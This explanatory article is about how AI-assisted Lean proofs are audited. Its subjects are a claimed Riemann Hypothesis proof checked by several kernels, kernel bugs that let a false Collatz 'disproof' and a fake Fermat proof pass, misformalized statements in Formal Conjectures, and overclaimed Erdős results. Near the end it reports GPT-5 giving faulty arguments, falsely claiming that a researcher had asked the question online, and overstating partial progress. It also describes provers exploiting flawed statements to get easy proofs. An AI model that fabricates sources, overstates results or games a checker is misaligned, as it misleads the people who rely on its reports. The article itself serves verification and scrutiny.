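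Sometimes the formal statement is correct but belongs to a different theorem. OpenAI supplied Lean code with about 290 of the 722 manuscripts it released in October 2026, and Buzzard found that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that it does.

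Authors also overstate their own results by accident. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the owners of a small website asked Buzzard's questions about the 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

For the Riemann Hypothesis, the first question was unusually easy to answer because Mathlib already had a definition that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, and Alpöge used it unchanged.

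The definition covers every complex number s that meets three conditions: the zeta function is zero at s (`riemannZeta s = 0`), s is not a trivial zero (no natural number n satisfies `s = -2 * (n + 1)`), and s is not 1. The conclusion, `s.re = 1 / 2`, is that the real part of s is ½. The second condition uses n + 1 because n can be 0 and the trivial zeros start at −2. The third is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

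A reader who wants to be certain must also follow `riemannZeta` back to its definition in Mathlib, but that is still far less work than checking 5,600 lines of new definitions.

The release also contains four other theorems. One is the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Mathematicians often use "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for much broader families of functions, which the release does not cover.

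### Does the code compile?

Compiling turns the source code into proof terms and submits them to the kernel. If a step fails, Lean reports an error at that point. This is the easiest check for a short file, but a long one can overwhelm an ordinary computer. When Buzzard first tried to compile the 13 million lines of Anthropic's Fermat proof, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

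He also ran the code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine. Lean is a full programming language, and compiling a file runs programs in it, because tactics are programs. In principle, these programs could delete the user's files or interfere with the check.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 modules of Alpöge's release without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day it appeared. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also reports that the 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 other supporting files on his machine matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out a doctored library. Volunteers later repeated the build in a sandbox without network access and got exactly the same proof.

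Lean changes from one release to the next, so an old file can stop compiling even if its mathematics is correct. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the latest version. An auditor therefore has to record the version used, which was Lean 4.33.1 for Alpöge's proof.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Code can compile and contain a theorem called `riemannHypothesis` without proving the Riemann Hypothesis. Somewhere in 17 million lines, the author or an AI system could have changed the meaning of a word in the theorem's statement. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's chat server, lists the complaints to expect about a doubtful proof: the file doesn't compile, it changes the theorem, or it assumes extra axioms.

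The program `comparator` checks for the second and third of these faults. The auditor writes a short file, called the challenge, which imports only trusted libraries and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The program then checks that the author's code, called the solution, contains a theorem with the same statement, including every definition it depends on. It also checks the axioms and passes the proof to one or more kernels. An auditor who trusts the challenge file doesn't have to look for altered definitions in the solution.

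The challenge for Alpöge's proof contains five theorems and imports only Mathlib. Two separately written tools, `comparator` and a comparison mode in a newer checker called con-leche, compared it with the release and confirmed that the statements match. The comparison would have failed if any definition the statements rely on had changed, no matter how convincing the theorem's name was.

Volunteers also combined Alpöge's result with an existing formal proof that the Riemann Hypothesis implies Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors. According to Maier, the combination has passed a complete `comparator` run. Because Robin's inequality is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis but uses quite different definitions, this is also a useful check on the formal statement of the hypothesis.

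### Is the proof valid?

The last question covers gaps, added axioms and errors in the checker itself. Gaps and added axioms are easy to find with the command `#print axioms`. It showed that all five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so none of them relies on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

A theorem's list of axioms can change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland found that the same one-line proof used two of the standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in Lean 4.36.0. The newer version filled in a routine fact with a different proof, which used the axiom of choice. A new entry on the list needs an explanation, but it isn't by itself evidence of a fault.

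To find out whether a kernel has made a mistake, auditors run the proof through other kernels. They first export the proof terms to a data file, which contains no programs to run and so can't interfere with the checker that reads it. For Alpöge's proof this file takes up about 62 gigabytes. Sutherland gave the following results at 22:05 UTC on 20 November:

| Checker | What it checked | Result | Time |
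|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, module by module | 175,187 compiled modules | accepted | finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | full export | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | full export, 1,468,418 declarations | accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, module by module | 175,187 compiled modules | accepted | finished about 21:55 UTC |
| Lean's own kernel, standard and hardened versions | full export | still running | no verdict yet |

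A thread is one of several streams of work that a computer runs at once. If all of nanoda's 80 threads were busy throughout, the run used about 37 hours of processor time. Lean's own kernel checks an export on a single thread, which explains why it had not finished.

None of the checkers found an invalid step, but some checks had to be repeated. Five modules hit lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. The older copy of con-leche that came with Lean 4.36.0 could not check the proof because it did not support one of the types in it. An audit needs to distinguish such a result from a rejection, as Sutherland's page does.

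### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean. The conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof was wrong, but it had no `sorry` and Lean's kernel accepted it.

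*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the Collatz proof relied on a programming mistake. Lean lets authors define types that contain themselves inside another type, as a tree may contain a list of smaller trees. For some of these definitions, the kernel failed to check one of the parts. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of `False`, the statement that has no proof in a consistent system. Anyone who can prove `False` can prove every other statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

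More worryingly, nanoda, the main independent kernel, had accepted the same false proof. It did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but this copy was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug that made it accept that part. Jeremy Chen had reported the bug shortly before, and nanoda's developers had already fixed it.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's kernels, suggested that both bugs came to light at about the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find them. Either way, bugs in checkers may not stay hidden until someone stumbles on them.

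De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work if users keep them up to date, since a false proof needed two distinct bugs to get past both. Later evidence supports him. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. The system found several, and nanoda caught all of them.

A second kernel offers little extra protection against a mistake in a design it shares with the first. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. nanoda is valuable because Chris Bailey wrote it separately, in another language.

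The Collatz proof passed only because it sent a definition directly to the kernel. Lean's front end, the much larger program that turns source code into proof terms, would have caught the error. De Moura calls suggestions to close this route misguided, because an attacker has other ways around the front end and the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself. Maier reports that some of the Riemann proof's code also skips the usual front-end checks. That leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, which makes it more important to check the proof with several kernels.

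Bugs outside the kernel can also make a false proof look valid. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used one to make a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem appear with check marks in Lean's editor. According to its report, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version in which Alpöge's proof was compiled. No one has suggested that his proof uses the bug, and the checks on the export guard against this kind of error because nanoda is written in Rust and Sutherland's instructions build con-leche with Lean 4.36.0, which came after the fix.

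### Checkers that come with a correctness proof

Running several kernels makes it unlikely that a programming mistake will go unnoticed, but doesn't rule it out. It also can't reveal a flaw in Lean's logical rules, because every kernel applies the same rules. Lean's developers have therefore begun to distribute kernels that come with a proof of their own correctness.

The first was con-leche. Claude wrote both the program and its proof, under heavy supervision by Breitner at the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics.

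A model is a translation that preserves truth. Lean's types become sets, and the values of a type become the elements of the corresponding set. A proof of a statement is a value of that statement's type, so any statement with a proof must correspond to a nonempty set. `False` corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would contain an element, a contradiction in set theory. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept such a proof.

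The proof that the checker is correct relative to set theory covers both the logical rules and the program that applies them, and it would have exposed the bug behind the Collatz disproof. The correctness proof for lean4lean did not yet cover the faulty part, but de Moura says that anyone trying to complete it would have found the error.

Despite the extra assurance, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking all of Mathlib. The check takes about 100 seconds on eight threads.

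Two weak points remain. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a faulty proof. The proof also covers con-leche's source code, not the compiled program that the computer runs, so a bug in Lean's compiler or in the library that handles very large numbers could still produce a wrong answer.

Breitner addressed the second problem with another kernel, con-ron. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Different compilers build the two programs and are very unlikely to have the same bug. By 22 November, con-ron had also accepted Alpöge's proof.

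### The certification

The Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on 21 November, the day after the proof was released. In it, they go through Buzzard's four questions, answer yes to each, and certify that the statement and the proof are correct. By the time it was published, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. When the proof appeared, Hindustan Times had written that checking it could take weeks.

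The certification slightly overstated which checks had finished. It names Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. Maier reports that, as of the morning of 22 November, the official kernel's runs on the full export were unfinished, as were the kernel stages of the main `comparator` run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. The official kernel had already accepted every compiled module, so the unfinished runs would have repeated its work on another copy of the proof. The gap is small because several other kernels had accepted the export, but the certification should have mentioned it.

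A reader might also worry about how often Claude was involved. It helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic also had money at stake, since the announcement came a day after its stock-market debut. Alpöge says a cynical reading of the timing is false. Readers don't need to settle that question to trust the result, because nanoda has a different author, dozens of other people compiled the code, and Sutherland published the files with instructions for repeating the checks. Claude's repeated involvement would be a more serious concern if there had been fewer volunteers.

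Repeating the checks takes a large computer. The full `comparator` run needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, and con-leche about 50. De Moura warns that the current approach to independent checking will not scale to the largest projects. One proof already has more than 50 million lines of Lean, and some people have proposed libraries of over a billion. His organization is working on more compact exports and ways to recheck only the parts that have changed. Until these exist, fewer people will be able to audit the largest proofs themselves.

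### What still requires trust

Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* also reports this remark. The evidence supports him, though a few assumptions remain.

Hardware faults are the least of these risks. A faulty processor or memory chip could make a checker return the wrong answer, but random faults could explain the result here only if different programs on different machines had all given the same wrong answer. Lean's developers also supply a hardened version of their kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, whereas an ordinary version might continue and return a wrong answer.

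The logic is a deeper assumption, but mathematicians largely make it already. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner on translating between set theory and a type theory closely related to Lean's. Everything in standard set theory can be translated into the type theory. The translation back needs a little more than the standard axioms, namely a hierarchy of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Most mathematicians would be astonished if these cardinals led to a contradiction, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A correctness proof such as con-leche's therefore always has to assume something.

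Kernels can't check whether Mathlib's definition expresses what Riemann meant, so confidence in the statement comes from people who have read the definition. Their task was manageable because the definition is short and the zeta function is familiar. A proof about newly defined objects would deserve less confidence, even if every kernel accepted it.

### Why the problem is still officially open

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the institute still listed the problem as unsolved, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma* also notes that the certification did not change the problem's official status. The institute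 considers a prize only after a solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Posting code on a personal website presumably doesn't start the two-year wait.

The rules assume that mathematicians accept a proof after reading and discussing it, but as of late November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain this one from beginning to end. He acknowledges that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, and in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he is presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, said the 250,000 pages surprised him more than the claim. Alpöge expects the proof can be made far simpler and plans to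 write it up properly and give talks on it.

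## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The auditors of the Riemann Hypothesis proof could rely on a definition in Mathlib that experts had already vetted. Most research problems need a new formal statement, and whoever writes it can get it wrong. A misformalization is a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. Lean checks a proof of a misformalization as strictly as any other, so a proof that passes is correct but proves a different theorem from the one intended.

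The kernel can't detect a mismatch between the formal statement and its intended meaning because it only checks the proof term against the formal statement. The original problem appears in the file only as a comment, if at all, and Lean ignores comments. Running more kernels doesn't help, since they all get the same two inputs.

Strong provers make the problem worse. A prover searches for any proof of the formal statement, so if an error in the statement allows an easier proof, the prover will probably find that proof before it solves the intended problem.

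### A definition that nothing satisfies

In May 2025 Google DeepMind released Formal Conjectures, a public repository of mathematical problems stated in Lean. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, print many of the errors that its contributors have fixed. One was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x − 1:

```lean
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
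  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Here `f.coeff i` is the coefficient of xⁱ, so the definition requires the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. Lean assigns a coefficient to every power of x, including powers that don't occur in the polynomial. In x² + 3x − 1, for example, the coefficient of x³ is 0, which is even. Every polynomial has finitely many terms, so no polynomial satisfies the definition, even though it sounds right.

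Any theorem about "polynomials with odd coefficients" then becomes true, whatever it claims about them. For example:

```lean
theorem no_root_at_one (f : Polynomial ℤ) (hf : f.HasOddCoeffs) :
    f.eval 1 ≠ 0 := by sorry
```

The theorem claims that a polynomial with odd coefficients never equals zero at x = 1. This is false in ordinary mathematics, because x − 1 has odd coefficients, 1 and −1, and equals zero at x = 1. In Lean, however, an author can replace the `sorry` with a valid proof. The assumption `hf` applies to every power of x, including powers higher than any in f. Those have coefficient 0, so `hf` implies that 0 is odd. Anything follows from this contradiction, including the theorem and the opposite claim that f is always zero at 1. The contributors fixed the definition by requiring odd coefficients only up to the polynomial's degree.

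Lean's conventions for arithmetic can also make a statement trivial. Division by zero returns 0, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0 (so 3 − 5 = 0), and division of natural numbers rounds down. The following line is a complete and valid proof that some real number has a reciprocal equal to zero:

```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof can go wrong in another way. Firsching and colleagues give the example of `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, where the solver must replace `sorry` with the answer. The rational number 1 is correct. But Lean determines the type of the numbers only after processing both sides, so the solver could also enter the natural number 0, because natural-number division rounds 1 / 2 down to 0. Problem authors in the repository must now fix the answer's type in advance. Even then, a solver asked for the smallest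 n with some property could reply "the smallest n with that property", and only a person can reject this as uninformative.

### Problem 124: the listed version and the original

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's system Aristotle on problem 124 from Bloom's list of Erdős problems, and it returned a complete Lean proof. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Harmonic co-founder Vlad Tenev's reaction: "Mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute".

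The problem starts with a set of whole-number bases, each at least 3. With bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, one can add up any distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of this kind, provided that the fractions 1/(d − 1), taken over all the bases d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 they add up to exactly 1, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

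The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power of each base. In a paper from 1996, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked for sums that use only powers above some chosen size, which rules out 1. They also required that the bases have no common factor, because without 1 a set of even bases could produce only even sums. Erdős repeated the question in two problem collections that appeared in 1997, but left out the condition on common factors. Bloom's website listed this version with 1 allowed, and it has a short solution:

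- Write all the powers in increasing order, with a 1 for each base. A known result called Brown's criterion states that every whole number is a sum of terms from such a list if the list starts with 1 and no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1.
- Let N be any term. For each base d, the powers below N are 1, d, d² and so on up to some last one. Their sum is (D − 1)/(d − 1), where D is the next power of d. Since D is at least N, the sum is at least (N − 1)/(d − 1).
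- Adding this up over all the bases gives at least N − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So N exceeds the sum of the earlier terms by at most 1, as Brown's criterion requires.

If 1 is not allowed, each base contributes 1 less to the sum, and the last step fails.

Lean users discussed the result in Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on their chat server. Buzzard wrote that before everyone went crazy, someone who knew the Erdős problems had to confirm that the statement was correct. He suspected a fault in the formal statement, which came from DeepMind's repository. Firsching and colleagues report that the statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis. Luckily, Aristotle's proof didn't use the hypothesis. If it had, it would not have settled even the easy version, only a special case of it.

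Bloom confirmed in the thread that Aristotle had solved a problem Erdős posed in at least one source. He added that it was the easier of two versions and that the proof appeared to contribute nothing to the harder one. He thought it possible that Erdős had meant the harder version and miswrote it in the later collections, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper offers weak evidence against it, since the paper does not mention the easy solution, which may simply have been overlooked. Erdős died in 1996, so he cannot confirm which version he meant.

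The formal statement therefore matched the listed question closely enough, but the listed question may not have been the one Erdős meant. A reviewer couldn't have discovered this possible mismatch by running Lean or by comparing the Lean code only with the website.

### Problem 728: repairing the question first

Problem 728 concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Erdős wanted to know how large the gap a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. In the listed version, ε and C are fixed positive constants, and the task is to find a and b that are both larger than εn and have a gap larger than C log n.

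As listed, the question is trivial when ε is less than 1, which is presumably the intended range. If a = b = n, the gap is also n, which is far larger than C log n when n is large, and the divisibility condition only requires n!·n! to divide itself. More generally, if a = n, then for any b the gap is b and both sides of the divisibility condition equal n!·b!.

People who discussed the problem on Bloom's website reconstructed a version that makes sense. It asks for a gap between C log n and C′ log n, for every C and every larger C′, when ε is small enough. This removes the trivial solutions. If a = n, then b equals the gap, so b would have to be larger than εn and smaller than C′ log n, which is impossible once n is large. A few small values of n can't settle the question either, because they can't cover every pair of constants.

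Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, the repository's page for the problem, gives the corrected formal statement. Its last condition was originally `a + b > n + C * log n`, and the correction adds `a + b < n + C' * log n`. The statement still subtracts natural numbers in `a + b - n`, which a careful reader would check, because Lean returns 0 when n is larger than a + b. The subtraction is harmless here because the other conditions already require a + b to be larger than n.

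In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to solve the reconstructed problem. The output was a Lean proof, which *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates into ordinary prose. The theorem gives infinitely many solutions for every pair of constants, with both a and b below (1 − ε)n, which excludes the family with a = n.

The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that k is the gap. After some cancelling, the task is to show that one binomial coefficient, "m + k choose k", divides another, "2m choose m". This holds if no prime p divides the first more often than the second, which is always true of primes above 2k. Kummer's theorem states that p divides "2m choose m" exactly as often as a carry occurs when one adds m to itself in base p. So the proof needs a number m that produces many carries in base p for each of the smaller primes, while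 none of m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. The proof counts the numbers between M and 2M that fail either requirement and finds that, for large M, there are too few of them to fill the whole range, so at least one suitable m exists.

Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on an initial attempt, and that the solution was in the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it. DeepMind's page says the result appears to answer the question in the spirit in which Erdős intended it. Lean certified the theorem, but people had to judge whether it answers Erdős's question.

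There is some reason to think they judged well. Sothanaphan mentions Erdős's earlier result that if a!·b! divides n! alone, the gap can't be larger than about log n. A natural next question would have been whether the extra factor (a + b − n)! allows a larger gap. But Tao noticed that the new proof works for gaps much larger than any multiple of log n, so even the reconstructed question may not be the most natural one.

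### How often statements are wrong

Firsching and colleagues count 7,559 statements in the repository, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations:

| Type | What went wrong | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The translation has a wrong quantifier or lacks a condition | 140 |
| Semantic | Lean's types or operations behave differently from what the author expected | 103 |
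| Implicit convention | The source omits a condition that experts take for granted | 23 |
| Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 |
| Syntactic | Misplaced brackets, for example | 9 |
| Mathematical | The source contains a mathematical error | 1 |

Problem 728 is the only mathematical error. The famous cases are unusual, because 87% of the fixed errors arose in translating a source that was correct and clear enough.

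These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes remain. An audit of 100 statements, sampled from those in the repository that are not open problems, comes closer. It found 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original. Four were impossible to prove as written. Three were weaker than the original, so someone could prove them and claim more than they had shown.

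Firsching and colleagues treat 14% as a lower bound. Half of the sample were textbook results and simple supporting statements, so the rate for research problems may well be higher. The sample is also weak evidence of how accurately AI systems formalize on their own, because people wrote the early entries by hand and most of the recent contributors use AI tools.

Even a 3% rate of overly weak statements can badly distort a list of solved problems. Suppose that 1,000 open problems have formal statements and that errors have made 30 of them easier to settle than intended. A prover that solves 2.5% of the sound statements, as DeepMind's agent did with the Erdős problems, would solve about 24 of the other 970. It might also solve all 30 of the faulty ones, and then more than half of its solutions would be spurious. This matches the experience of the repository's maintainers, who mostly discover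 misformalizations when they inspect the proofs and disproofs that automated provers find.

The two density errors in DeepMind's Erdős trial are examples. Problem 125 uses the same kind of sum as problem 124, but with only the bases 3 and 4, for which the fractions add up to 5/6. Such sums then can't reach many numbers, and the question was whether the reachable ones have positive density. Density is based on the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set. The natural density is the value this share approaches as N grows, and it doesn't exist if the share never settles on one value. The lower density, roughly the lowest level to which the share keeps returning, always exists.

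If the formal question is whether a set has positive natural density, a prover can answer "no" just by showing that the set's share of the integers up to n never settles to a limit as n grows. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that after their agent found a proof for natural density, the wording of problem 125 changed to "lower density", and that part of problem 741 changed to "upper density" for the same reason. The agent solved both corrected versions.

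The agent needed more help with a problem from Ben Green's list of open questions. The problem asks whether two families of functions are the same, and the agent solved it for real-valued functions. Green, who happened to be available, then told the researchers that he had meant complex-valued functions. The agent couldn't immediately solve that version. A numerical search found a possible counterexample, the researchers formalized the claim that it works, and the agent proved the claim.

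### Ways to catch a wrong statement

The most direct safeguard is expert review. Every contribution to Formal Conjectures needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, and Mathlib maintainers and other experts audited the initial collection before its release. In DeepMind's trial, experts checked each statement again after the agent had solved it. Reviewers are better at noticing a missing hypothesis or a misread source than code that reads correctly but means something else, such as the definition of odd coefficients. All 14 unfaithful statements in the audit had been open to review.

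Authors can also test a definition by proving simple consequences of it. For the odd coefficients, an author might prove that x − 1 satisfies the definition and that x − 2 doesn't. The first proof would have failed at once and exposed the mistake. The repository contains 2,144 such tests, and 98% of them have proofs. Another 608 statements develop the basic theory of new definitions.

Testing a definition on an example catches an error only if the example exposes it. One natural test of a definition of density is to check that the even numbers have density ½. They do under natural, lower and upper density, so this test couldn't have revealed that problem 125 used the wrong one. The test would need a set whose share of the numbers up to n keeps fluctuating as n grows, without settling on a value. Testing the definitions also can't show that the theorem itself lacks a condition.

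A third method is to have automated provers try to prove and disprove the formal statement. DeepMind runs AlphaProof on new contributions before accepting them, and provers are run regularly on statements across the repository. For example, a condition in an internal draft of problem 918 required certain infinite graphs to need exactly ℵ₀ colours, the smallest infinite number, and AlphaProof found a trivial solution. Erdős had published the problem twice, and one of the two papers had "at most ℵ₀" instead. This method works well for catching statements that are much too easy or obviously false. It can't catch an error that leaves the problem about as hard as before, and half the unfaithful statements in the audit had errors of this kind.

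Researchers can also write a second formulation and prove it equivalent to the first, as volunteers did in effect when they connected the Riemann Hypothesis with Robin's inequality. Two formulations that use different definitions are unlikely to contain matching mistakes. However, the proof of equivalence may be hard to find, and it doesn't help if both formulations are based on the same misunderstanding of the question.

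Any two true statements are equivalent, so once someone has proved both, a proof that they are equivalent adds nothing. The equivalence is informative only if its proof doesn't depend on the proof under audit. The equivalence with Robin's inequality meets this condition because it was formally proved before Alpöge's proof existed.

Authors can avoid many mistakes by using Mathlib's definitions, which other people have reviewed and used in many proofs. Someone would probably have noticed an error in a basic definition when a well-known theorem couldn't be proved. But an author can still apply a sound definition in the wrong place. Problem 274 asks whether a group, a set with an operation similar to addition, can be divided into pieces of different sizes, where each piece is a shifted copy of a subgroup. The first formal version used Mathlib's `Partition` for subgroups. In that setting, subgroups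 "cover" the group if they generate it, meaning that every element can be produced by combining elements of the subgroups. The subgroups don't have to contain every element, so the formal statement allowed divisions that leave parts of the group out.

Finally, it helps if someone other than the prover writes the statement before a proof exists, since the statement then can't be adapted to what the prover managed to show. Several major results of 2026 had this protection. Formal proofs of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and of a solution to the Hopf problem both used statements already in Formal Conjectures. According to Firsching and colleagues, OpenAI's formalization of its Navier–Stokes result also uses the repository's statement, with changes only to imports, notation and similar details. However, writing the statement in advance doesn't prevent mistakes in the original, such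 as the extra hypothesis in problem 124.

### Short statements and long ones

How much work these checks take depends on the statement and the definitions behind it, not on the length of the proof. A few experts can examine the Lean statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in an afternoon, even if nobody could read a 17-million-line proof of it.

Formalizations of conjectures about integer sequences are also easy to check. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on the conjectures from DeepMind's second trial, rates the risk of misformalization as relatively low because the conjectures generally involve only whole numbers and elementary operations, and no long chains of definitions.

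The risk grows quickly with the number of new definitions a statement needs. Suppose each new definition independently has a 2% chance of containing a mistake that matters. A statement with five of them would be wrong about 10% of the time, and a statement with 200 would be wrong about 98% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real mistakes aren't independent and testing removes many of them, but they suggest why the thousands of lines of definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem are so hard to vet.

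A short statement can still be wrong, as Problem 728 was. It fits on one line and uses only terms a first-year student knows. Because it is so short, the people on Bloom's website could see what was wrong with it, discuss what Erdős had probably meant, and agree on a repair. They could do this without understanding any proof.

Reviewers can also test the formal definition of a familiar term against known facts. For example, the even numbers have density 1/2, so a definition of density that gives a different answer is wrong. If an author has just invented a term, there may be no such facts, and reviewers can only compare the definition with the author's description of what the term should mean.

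## Whether a correct proof is new

A result can be decades old even if its proof is valid and its formal statement is exactly what the problem's author meant. Lean's kernel checks a proof without comparing it to earlier papers, so it accepts a rediscovery just as it accepts a first proof. Someone has to search the literature to find out whether the result is new.

Whether a correct proof is new matters because solving an open problem is strong evidence that an AI system can do research, while finding or repeating a published solution is evidence of a different ability. OpenAI confused the two in October 2025.

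### Ten solutions already in print

Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, had been trying ChatGPT as a way to check the literature. Scientific American reports that he entered an Erdős problem and got back a reference to a published solution. He then contacted Mark Sellke, who was on leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI. They used GPT-5 to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

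The first announcements were fairly careful. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Finding a solution can mean looking it up or working it out, but "previously unsolved" left only the second meaning. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

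Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math* (Ha, 2025) quotes his explanation of what "open" means on the site: "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom didn't know about. Weil deleted his post.

Some of the criticism was also overstated. GPT-5 had supplied references to other people's papers, and it was OpenAI's staff who claimed the solutions were new, yet Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own.

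### What the searches involved

Sébastien Bubeck and other OpenAI researchers regard this kind of literature search as an achievement in itself. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) calls the model "often uniquely effective" at it. In one chapter, Sawhney and Sellke explain that the usual prompt was a link to or screenshot of the problem, with an instruction to search for a solution even though the website listed the problem as open.

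Problem 339, which started the effort, comes from a 100-page paper full of other problems. About 700 later works cite that paper, and a person would have had to work out which were relevant. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt.

Other solutions were harder to recognize:

- Problem 515 asks about an integral involving a function of a complex variable. The paper that settles it proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary, and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem.
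- The solution to problem 1043 appears as a brief remark between two theorems. Most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.
- For a partial result on problem 750, GPT-5 had to add a step. The problem asks for a network in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links between them. The paper it found shows that nearly all of the m points split into two groups with no links inside either group. GPT-5 observed that the larger group is what the problem asks for.

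OpenAI has an interest in making the searches sound impressive, but anyone can look up the references. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. The third example also shows that finding a solution and working one out are not sharply distinct.

### A proof without its source

Bubeck and colleagues also include a warning from two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It amounts to finding how many networks one must draw on the same n points so that every group of two or more points has an odd number of links between its points in at least one network.

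At first, GPT-5 kept giving roughly n as the answer and offered several faulty arguments. It also made a false claim that one of the two researchers had asked the question on a website and received that answer. When challenged, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 networks, rounded down, are necessary. The researchers then found a construction showing that this many are enough.

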